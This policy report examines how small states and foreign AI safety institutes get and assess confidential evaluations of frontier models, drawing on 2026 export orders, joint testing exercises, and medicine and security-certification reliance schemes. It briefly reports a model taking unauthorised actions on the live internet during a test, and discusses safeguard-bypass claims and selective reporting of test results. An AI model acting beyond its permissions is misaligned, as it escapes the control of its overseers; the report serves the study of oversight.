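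Financial supervisors did better than most cyber agencies at getting briefings. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos a major cyber risk in a speech on 15 April. British banks got a briefing within days, and the US Treasury and Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large American banks soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In May, Anthropic was preparing at his request to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. The date of the briefing was not public, and Anthropic and the Board did not immediately comment.

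Such a briefing could be more useful to a supervisor than a benchmark score, because it concerns the systems that banks run. Most small states are not members of the Board, but its regional groups include about 70 other jurisdictions and could pass on a version of the briefing. Some supervisors wanted more than a briefing and were pressing to use the model themselves or to have a regulator use it for them.

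### June: wider access, then none

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of those countries, which includes India, Japan, Sweden and New Zealand but none in Africa or Latin America. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026).

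Anthropic also made a formal offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after several weeks of talks with the Commission and a meeting in San Francisco. Kauno diena, a Lithuanian newspaper, reported that the two sides had yet to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. If ENISA used Mythos to test its own networks, Anthropic might learn where they were weak. A government that receives someone else's test results doesn't expose its networks in this way.

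On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Brookings notes, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said its other models were unaffected, so the order apparently did not cover Mythos Preview, which the foreign partners had just received.

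The order rested on a finding that few people could check. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details, and officials had described the evidence only orally. Anthropic reviewed a report that it took to be the basis of the order. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix the flaws, which other public models could do without any bypass. It also said that AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government may have known more than it said. Foreign governments could not easily tell who was right. A one-page summary of the American finding, sent in confidence to AISI, would at least have let a second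 group of experts check it.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France the following week. President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and said he had forcefully urged the US to share its most advanced AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*. He also wanted the countries' security agencies to work together directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Altman's proposal would suit a small state better than Macron's, because the forum could supply results to countries that will never test the models themselves. But participants reported only a number of proposals and a feeling that something was needed. The Paris Call took up common testing in November,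 but the US did not sign it.

The US relaxed the order in two steps. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June the US let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

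Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed with approved organisations while Anthropic worked with the government on widening access, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. It is therefore unclear when most foreign organisations could use Mythos 5. In August, AISI reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, so AISI had access to it at some point, but the test may have predated the order.

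### Whether the export order covered test results

The order seems to have covered only the models, not information about them. Anthropic describes it as suspending access to the two models. The letter that ended it, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says that Anthropic no longer needs a licence for the export or "deemed export" of "the Mythos or Fable models". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. Neither description mentions evaluations. So in June AISI could probably have told Norway what it already knew about Fable 5's safeguards, if its agreement with Anthropic allowed that.

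Some parts of the record might still have been risky to send under American export rules, which can cover technical information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. A cautious lawyer might have held back training details and perhaps elicitation methods. A published score would have been safe to send, since the rules generally exclude published information.

The order did more harm to future results than to existing ones. AISI could not run new tests on either model while they were switched off, and even if Anthropic had kept them running for Americans, AISI's foreign staff could not have used them. A government order that does not mention evaluation can therefore deprive a foreign institute, and the small states that rely on it, of future results.

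### September: AISI misses Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for vetted US organisations only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested the model before release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the report, quotes a British government source as saying that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office had reportedly already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to advanced models.

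The government was calmer in public, and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. It had said in its launch post that it was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

AISI, like anyone with an account, could still test Fable 5.1. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Tests of Fable 5.1 would therefore probably understate what Mythos 5.1 could do for someone with full access.

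On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but seems to count Mythos 5.1 twice.

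The White House was asking to go first, not to exclude AISI permanently. But a delay of a few weeks can still leave AISI with no access before launch. The delay would matter less if the American centre sent AISI its conclusions as soon as it reached them. It is not publicly known whether the centre sent AISI anything about Mythos 5.1 under their existing memorandum.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allowed Anthropic to give AISI Mythos 5.1 but did not require it to.

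### Why access was limited

Anthropic's stated reason, security, fits the April decision well. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe flaws in the major operating systems and browsers, whose maintainers needed time to write patches. IT Pro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentions a suspicion that the caution was partly marketing. The caution could have been both justified and good publicity. But the danger of letting people use a model is a weak reason not to tell cyber agencies what it can do. AISI published its conclusion six days after the announcement, with no obvious ill effects.

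The Decoder instead attributes Europe's position to the EU's lack of a body that could deal with Anthropic at AISI's technical level. AISI had a large staff and good relations with developers, while the AI Office had struggled to hire. This probably explains much of the difference between Britain and its neighbours in April, but it doesn't explain why AISI, which was just as capable in September, didn't get access to the model then.

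US policy best explains what happened in June, when there was a written order, and probably in September. The White House had asked Anthropic in the spring not to distribute Mythos more widely for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. The official who spoke to Politico said that reviewing models first was the policy for "every new frontier model". But nobody has shown that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported it three weeks after the launch, and AISI did get to test Astra, which came out the same week. Perhaps the US had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or perhaps Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI.

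Anthropic had reason to be careful. According to Minval Politika, it was worth nearly $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks. The US government had also shown in June that it could take Anthropic's best products off the market in an afternoon. Commercial caution is therefore hard to separate from US policy, because fear of the government is also a commercial motive.

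This case involved one company, one unusually capable family of models, and a government that changed its position twice in four months, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next launch. It does show that a foreign institute can lose early access even if it is skilled, well funded and run by a close ally. It is much weaker evidence about whether holders of test results would refuse to share them, because most of the public argument was about using the models, and hardly anyone seems to have asked for a confidential test record. The financial supervisors, who wanted to understand the danger, were at least promised a briefing.

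### What dependent countries could do

Two think tanks have proposed remedies for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI developer. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the June order as a reminder that much of the world depends on the US government's whims. It sets out four possible futures, based on how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the US has the means and the motive to keep the best models to itself.

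Its main advice is to control something the AI supply chain can't do without, since this would be valuable in almost every future. The Netherlands is a good test because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. In April the Dutch cyber agency still lacked the technical details it wanted, so a government with leverage gets information only if it uses that leverage to ask. By June the Netherlands was on the list of countries with access to Mythos Preview, but so were several countries without a comparable company. Most small states control no such chokepoint and could not build one in time.

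Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the export order, argues that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they work together. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), an earlier Chatham House paper names four strategies for middle powers: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, pool efforts with similar countries, or combine several suppliers.

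The Mythos case weakens the argument for relying on close alignment with the US. Britain is about as closely aligned as a country can be, yet its AISI was at one point without Mythos 5.1. Using several suppliers worked a little better, because AISI still had Astra to test. But the White House made the same request of both companies, so using two American suppliers gives little protection against American policy. Negotiating as a group worked best. The Commission acted for 27 states, most of which could not have got a meeting with Anthropic alone, and won ENISA an offer of access, though the terms were still open when the offer became public.

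Both think tanks are mainly concerned with countries that want to use advanced AI. A state that only wants to protect its hospitals can ask for less, and the US could agree without letting the model leave the country. The state could seek a written assurance that any future export order will exempt test conclusions and security warnings, so that these can still be shared while the model is switched off. AISI could ask for the same assurance, and for a promise that when the US insists on testing a model first, it will share its conclusions before the launch.

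## Whether a recipient can trust and use a result it did not produce

If the American centre did send AISI its conclusions before a launch, AISI would still have to decide how far to rely on them. Another organisation's results may be wrong, or they may be correct but selective because the holder withheld less flattering ones. Even correct and complete results may reveal little about how the model behaves in the recipient's language or against the recipient's computers.

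The best evidence about errors comes from three joint tests that the Network's members ran to improve their methods rather than to judge the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) had found no later published joint test by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and exam questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
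| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages; hacking tasks for Mistral Large | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK |
| Agents, July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two for each set of tasks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

### One model, three scores

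In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, along with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 89.9% in Singapore's, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The institutes then compared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A ministry that had received only the original figure would have thought the model made nearly three times as many mistakes as it did. The usual margin of error would not have accounted for this discrepancy, because it covers only chance variation.

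The scores differed more on the reading test, though nobody had made a mistake. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, on a scale that rewards answers for being complete and adding nothing wrong. The US had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. A cyber agency should usually prefer the score from the evaluator that tried hardest to get good answers from the model, since attackers will try hard too. A ministry whose staff will type plain questions may learn more from the lower scores. The institutes found it useful to report the range of scores from different approaches, and a recipient could ask for that range.

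### Faults in the grading and the test environment

In the later exercises, an AI model graded the answers and native speakers checked the grades. In the multilingual exercise, the grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but still gave the harmful information. The grader often judged these answers by their warnings.

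Grading was harder still for agents, which use tools and take several steps. The two automated graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and were usually more lenient. Relying on them alone would probably have made the agents look safer than they were.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hacking tasks also had faults. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the scores may understate their hacking ability.

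The report also contradicts itself. In the statistical analysis, raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's replies are) hurt Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's. The list of key findings reverses the two models, as does the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The analysis is probably right, because a separate part of the report shows Model E's average score falling by about 39% as the temperature rose. Someone with only the summary could not have noticed the contradiction.

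Besides the model version and settings, a recipient should ask who or what graded the answers, how often human reviewers disagreed, whether the evaluators confirmed that every task was solvable, and how much they did to raise the score. It should also ask when they chose the method, because a token limit that was ample in 2025 could lead evaluators to badly underestimate a newer model. In the agent exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

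### What silence means

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that selection should not matter much. They were writing about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, but the argument also applies to developers and test results.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone knows that each developer has a score, and a developer can prove its score but can't fake it. If all the developers stay silent, regulators will assume that each has the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing, so regulators can treat silence as bad news.

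The argument fails if a developer might not have run the test at all, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A developer with a bad score can then hide among those that have none. Let q be the probability that a developer ran the test, and suppose that developers hide scores below some cut-off t. The silent developers are now a mixture of those that never ran the test, whose average would be 50, and those hiding a score, whose average is t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average of the whole mixture. Solving for t gives

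t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If there is a 75% chance that a developer ran the test, the developer hides every score below 33. Even if the chance is 99%, it can hide scores below 9, the ones a regulator would most want to see.

The argument also fails if regulators can't check the claims, because a developer with a score of 20 can say it got 90. A developer can also report only the best of several real results. If a test misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time, a developer that runs five independent versions has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one result that shows no danger, and it can report only that one.

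Most small states don't know which tests developers and institutes have run, and they can rarely check the results they receive. They also can't safely assume that an institute that shares nothing has found a problem. AISI had no results for Mythos 5.1 at launch because it had no access to the model, and an institute that does have results may be under an NDA. Institutes can also share results selectively, for example by leaving out a finding that would upset a developer they depend on.

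### Ways to catch selection

A register of tests would deal with the problem that Dye identified. The evaluator would enter each test before starting it, with a code name for the model, the date, and the score that would count as dangerous. Afterwards it would record that a result exists and who holds it, but not the result itself. This register would be much less sensitive than the register of models and results described earlier, so more states could see it. A regulator could ask for a missing result by name. The holder should have to give a reason for withholding it, such as an embargo, so that regulators don't mistake an ordinary delay for a bad score.

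The institutes in the pilot discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results, so they are already familiar with the idea. Its weakness is that a developer could leave its internal tests unregistered. When an outside evaluator takes part in a test, it can make its own entry in the register.

A second evaluator can catch errors as well as selection. In the earlier invented example, a regulator could spend 2 million to prevent a possible loss of 20 million, and one imperfect test reduced its expected cost to 0.38 million. Suppose an equally accurate and independent evaluator repeats the test whenever the first result is positive, and the regulator acts only if both results are positive. The expected cost falls to 0.29 million, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the second evaluator is needed only 14% of the time. The saving depends on the evaluators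 not sharing blind spots.

The cheapest check is to send an expert to read some transcripts under supervision. The expert should choose them at random, since the holder might leave out unfavorable ones. If an automated grader is wrong 23% of the time, an expert who regrades ten random transcripts has a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the grader is wrong only 2% of the time, even twenty transcripts give only a 33% chance. A short visit can therefore show that the grading is bad, but not that it is nearly perfect. The expert also can't discover from the transcripts a test that the holder never mentioned, and so should bring the register.

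### Whether a result holds locally

Results about a model's dangerous abilities apply fairly well in other countries, more so than results about its safeguards and everyday reliability. An attacker can give a model instructions in English whatever language the victim speaks, so a British finding about hacking is relevant in Malta if Malta runs similar software.

In the multilingual exercise, reviewers judged about 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, averaged across languages. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, although English did worse than other languages on privacy. The weakest area was resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the category.

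The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can also be less effective when a prompt mixes languages. This matters to English-speaking countries too, because an attacker can choose whichever language works best. Testing safeguards only in English may make them look stronger than they are.

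A good local score can also mislead. In the agent exercise, one model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers concluded that the model was less able to carry out the harmful instructions in Farsi, not more careful. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A government that relied on the result could therefore underestimate the risk of the next version.

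Grading can also depend on which country's law the grader applies. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that reproduced the poem would not have infringed copyright there, but a grader applying another country's law could have marked it down.

A small state can check much of this itself once a model is public. The prompts from the multilingual exercise and the Singaporean software that ran them are free online. If Tanzania wanted to choose a chatbot for a public service, two Swahili speakers could each grade 200 answers in about seven hours, at two minutes an answer. If about 80% were acceptable, the margin of error would be roughly 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 31 points, but not a slight lag behind English.

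A lack of computing power rarely prevents tests like this. Adan and colleagues describe how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition in two African languages with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. South African universities tested models on five local languages with no outside funding, using their own hardware, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

The state should spend most of its effort on questions that a foreign institute wouldn't think to ask. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. The state could write similar tasks about the scams its police see most often, or about its own tax forms. It would still have to rely on others for tests of unreleased models and tests with the safeguards off.

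### The case for publishing instead

Many of these problems would be smaller if institutes published their results. Every state would get them at once, including those that no institute had thought to put on its list of recipients, and outsiders could criticise the method. States would also not have to stay on good terms with an institute to keep receiving its results. A state that gets results as a favour may hesitate to complain about them for fear of losing access.

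The joint exercises support this view. Anyone can see the mix-up between Models E and F because the full report is public. If the institutes had given ten agencies only a confidential summary, perhaps none would have spotted it. Private sharing also makes selective reporting easier, because a holder can send different parts of a record to recipients who may not be allowed to compare them. At the very least, an agreement should let recipients of the same result discuss it with each other.

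The argument for sharing results confidentially instead of publishing them is that unpatched flaws, private test questions and ways around a model's safeguards are too harmful to publish, and that recipients need some results before launch, while those results are still secret. Without confidential sharing, most states would realistically get none of this information.

Publication doesn't guarantee a useful result, either. The multilingual report names both models but doesn't match them to their scores, so a Tanzanian official can't tell which one did so much worse in Swahili. A confidential version could have included that information. Both models are open-weight, so the official could find out by rerunning the test, but that would not work for an unreleased model.

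Supporters of publication are right that secrecy should need a reason, and that most conclusions, methods and error rates should be public, along with the register of tests. But dangerous details and some results before launch should stay confidential, as defenders of confidential sharing argue. A holder could respect both arguments by publishing by default and giving a reason and a review date for each part it withholds.

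### The staff a recipient needs

There is no agreed minimum number of staff for a recipient, but four people could probably do the work. One should be able to read an evaluation method, rerun a public test and recognise a score that looks wrong. Another should know which software the country's hospitals, banks and ministries use, and whom to call when it has a flaw. A third would negotiate agreements, store the results and handle requests to disclose them. The fourth would organise tests in the local language and stand in for the first.

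Kenya's experience suggests that this is realistic. Its institute had four credited authors in each of the two later exercises. They graded and analysed the Swahili answers, and for the second exercise they also wrote the new fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking attempts. They may have had uncredited help.

A state with only two people to spare should choose the evaluation specialist and the person who knows the country's software, and borrow the rest. Even Australia, which has far more resources, used experts from five outside research organisations for the multilingual exercise, according to its Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A small state could ask a university biologist to be on call for results about biological weapons, but would need to arrange the biologist's security clearance first. Native speakers who grade ordinary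 answers don't need to see anything secret.

Several small states could also share a team. If six states each paid for one specialist, in subjects such as hacking, biology, statistics and AI agents, each would have access to all six. Every state would still need someone at home who knew its own systems. The states could take turns sending a visiting expert. Two team members could read each important result independently, so that one person's mistake did not mislead all six governments.

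Countries already do some of this work together. Partly to share their expertise, Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as the paperwork for a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). In 2026 Singapore also brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in AI apps, in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages (Singapore AISI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*).

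Weaker members of a shared team can remain as dependent as before. In all three Network exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and the documents don't show whether either country chose its role. Either way, Kenya has no documented right to rerun the tests it helped write.

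Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead part of the work, get direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately and to keep using the shared tests. Small states could put these terms in their own agreement. The team would also need each holder's permission to brief all its members, as a regional institute would.

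## How other regulators share confidential assessments

Medicines regulators in dozens of countries routinely get each holder's permission to receive confidential assessments that they could not have produced themselves. They receive the assessments on standard terms and then make their own decisions.

### The WHO procedure for medicines

A company usually has to register a medicine with a country's regulator before selling it there. The regulator checks that the medicine works, is safe and is made properly. Many countries can't afford the scientists and factory inspections this takes. The World Health Organization (WHO) does much of the same work, called prequalification, for products that United Nations agencies may buy. Since a pilot in 2012, its collaborative registration procedure has let national regulators read the results.

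Under the rules in WHO (2016), a regulator joins by signing a participation agreement and naming up to three employees who may open the reports. Each of them signs a personal undertaking and gets a secret access code. WHO does not accept changes to the wording of these forms, so nobody has to pay lawyers to negotiate them.

The company decides whether to use the procedure for a particular product. In each country where it applies for registration, it submits the same technical file that WHO approved and signs a separate form allowing WHO to send its reports to that country's regulator. The company can pull out at any time, and the regulator must then stop using what it received.

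Within 30 days of getting the form, WHO puts its full assessment and inspection reports on a restricted website, along with any laboratory results. The regulator can ask WHO to explain them. Some material may be missing, because a supplier can keep its method of making the active ingredient secret even from the company that sells the medicine. WHO then needs the supplier's consent as well as the company's to share that material. Similarly, an AI developer may need the evaluator's consent before it shares test items.

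The regulator has 90 days to decide, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and WHO expects most decisions within 60. The regulator may disagree with WHO, and its options range from recognising WHO's conclusion to organising a second review (WHO, 2017). It must report its decision to WHO within another 30 days and explain any departure from WHO's conclusions. WHO therefore learns how regulators used its reports, whereas an AI institute that only emailed a summary might never learn how it was used.

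The duties continue after registration. If WHO accepts a change to the product, such as a new factory, the company has 30 days to submit the change to national regulators that require it. If WHO suspends the product, it tells the regulators that have approved or are reviewing the product, and explains why.

### Confidentiality and its limits

A regulator may use the reports only to register that product and to supervise it afterwards. It may show them only to people who need them for this work and have accepted equally strict terms. The duty of confidence has no end date. When this work ends, the regulator must destroy the reports, except for copies in its official archive.

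A strict reading of the purpose clause could hinder warnings. A regulator that noticed a hygiene problem in an inspection report might not be allowed to use that finding against another medicine from the same factory. An AI agreement that copied this clause would need the previously proposed advance permission for warnings.

WHO's agreement has a sensible rule for when disclosure laws conflict with confidentiality. A regulator that is legally required to release information must immediately tell WHO and the company and give them a chance to object. The agreement doesn't override the law, so the regulator isn't promising confidentiality it can't legally provide.

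The agreement sets no fines. Disputes the parties can't settle go to arbitration, and WHO keeps its legal immunity, so a company would struggle to sue WHO in a national court over a leak. The more practical threat to a careless regulator is probably that companies would stop signing consent forms for its country.

WHO also runs a procedure for products that a well-resourced national or regional regulator has assessed. The company and that regulator supply the reports, and WHO passes them on unredacted. According to *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2026), eight such regulators have taken part, including the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and those of Britain, Switzerland and Australia. The receiving regulators are responsible for giving enough assurance that they will protect the data (WHO, 2018).

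The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not on the list. South Africa's regulator complained in WHO (2024), a set of presentations to manufacturers, that FDA reports "are not easy to obtain". A sharing system for AI could likewise function without the United States, but it would lack much of the evidence.

### Registrations and delays

At the end of 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community took part in the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The parallel procedure had 68 national regulators and the Caribbean Community. WHO counted 198 new registrations in 2025 and 1,712 in total, including those under smaller versions of the procedure for diagnostic tests and for mosquito nets and similar products. In 2018, 36 countries took part and there were about 400 registrations, according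 to *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*. The median time for diagnostics was 71 days (WHO, 2026).

Regulators decided on 53% of prequalified products within the 90-day target in 2025, down from 69% in 2024 and below WHO's goal of 60%. Under the parallel procedure, the share decided on time rose from 46% to 67% over the same period. That procedure's median time in 2025 was 111 working days, or about five months, which looks inconsistent with 67% on time. The median probably includes the time companies take to respond, which the target excludes.

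Registrations appear slower in one company's own count. Macleods, an Indian manufacturer, had 403 registrations through the procedure by December 2024, roughly a quarter of the total. Only 26 took three months or less, and 105 took more than a year. Macleods presumably counts from the day it files, while WHO's target period starts only when the regulator has a complete application and access to the reports. A government that copied the procedure for AI should publish times from both starting points, because a hospital waiting for a warning is affected by the whole delay.

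Even these delays may be an improvement. *A rapid assessment of the National Regulatory Systems for medical products in the Southern African Development Community*, which surveyed regulators about 2016 and 2017, found that registration took about 501 days on average. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that products WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012 typically took four to seven years to get from their first submission anywhere to registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries. Roldão Santos reports that most participating regulators told researchers the WHO procedure had saved them about 180 days per product.

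None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Companies choose which products to submit to the procedure and where, and a product that has already satisfied WHO would probably do better than average in an ordinary review too. The saving is plausible because the regulator has less to check, but its size is uncertain.

### Why a full report doesn't guarantee a quick decision

Macleods blamed extra national requirements and slow replies from a few regulators. Some countries wanted their own stability tests or a comparison with a locally sold product. Others insisted on inspecting the factory again, although WHO advises against repeating recent inspections. A regulator may have a good reason for a local test, but if it repeats everything, it loses much of the benefit of the shared report.

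South Africa had to change its law before its regulator could rely on foreign assessments, and then had to write guidelines and train its assessors. It joined in 2016 and had registered 26 medicines this way by December 2024. About 40% of applications had run into difficulties, though none had in 2024. The regulator valued getting the reports directly from WHO rather than from the applicant. This protects against the selective reporting discussed earlier, because the company can't remove unfavorable pages.

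Thailand's experience suggests that regulators meet their target times more often with practice. All four products in its first group, from 2017 to 2022, took longer than the target. In 2023, two of 11 were on time. In 2024, all 11 approvals were on time, but eight applications were still pending, and some of those may have finished late. Thai officials said the abbreviated reports they received in the early years did not contain enough information. A small state that wanted to restrict an AI product could have the same problem with a one-page summary.

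The procedure's best-known recent success is lenacapavir, a long-acting drug that prevents HIV infection. Zambia approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. Both relied on an assessment by EMA, which evaluates some medicines intended for use outside the EU and involves experts from the target countries.

The 12 days cover only the final step, however. South Africa had begun its own review in March, at the same time as EMA, and approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia. Reliance saved Zambia a lot of work, but Zambia still had to wait for EMA to finish. A state that relies on AISI would also have to wait, and if AISI got a model late, a fast procedure at home couldn't make up the time.

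### Common Criteria certificates for secure products

Governments have a different arrangement for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to test its product against the Common Criteria, an international standard. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

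Common Criteria India's *International Partners* divides members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) into "authorizing" participants, which issue certificates, and "consuming" participants, which only agree to recognise them. Australia, Canada and France issue certificates, according to Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*. Cyprus, represented by its Digital Security Authority, joined as a consuming participant in July 2025. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined shortly after Bangladesh, bringing the total to 36 participants. The total may have risen since, because ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)* (2026) announces a ceremony for new members on 29 September 2026.

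A state with plenty of expertise can still be a consumer. Britain, for example, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts them. The roles of issuer and consumer also differ from the proposed tiers of Network membership, because a consuming state can read the same published documents as everyone else.

The laboratory and the certification body produce two reports. The certification report is public and identifies the product and version, summarises the tests and states the conditions under which the result holds. The evaluation technical report contains the laboratory's detailed findings and reasoning, which could help an attacker. Normally only the laboratory, the certification body and others with permission can read it, so Cyprus would accept a certificate without seeing the technical report.

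In smart card testing, laboratories can share part of the restricted report. One company often makes the chip and another writes the software on it. The laboratory that tested the chip can prepare a shorter version of its technical report for the laboratory testing the finished card, with the facts needed to avoid repeating the chip tests. An AI institute could similarly prepare a technical extract for a regulator testing a chatbot built on a model the institute had already evaluated.

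Governments agreed to rely on each other's certificates only up to a certain level of assurance. The standard has seven levels, and higher ones require deeper testing. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that the arrangement covers the lowest two, or up to the fourth if the product follows requirements that an international technical community has developed for its type. A certificate for a higher level still counts abroad, but generally only as level two. The participants were evidently much more willing to trust foreign results where the methods were simple or agreed.

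The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty by any body that recognises it. The Centre recommends buying certified products, but its page also carries alerts about newly found flaws, including some in Citrix's NetScaler products in October 2026. Buyers still have to install updates and decide whether the tested configuration resembles their own.

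### Promises between drug regulators

Drug regulators with more capacity often exchange confidential information directly. Under 21 CFR 20.89, the FDA may give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information if it decides that sharing would serve public health or a similar purpose listed in the regulation. The foreign regulator must show that it has the legal power to protect the information and promise in writing not to disclose it without permission from the FDA or the owner.

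The FDA normally also needs the owner's consent to share trade secrets about how a drug is made. In 2012, Congress relaxed this requirement for information from drug inspections, if the foreign government has shown that it can protect the information. In 2017, after years of exchanging partly redacted reports, the FDA and the EU agreed on terms that allowed the FDA to share full inspection reports.

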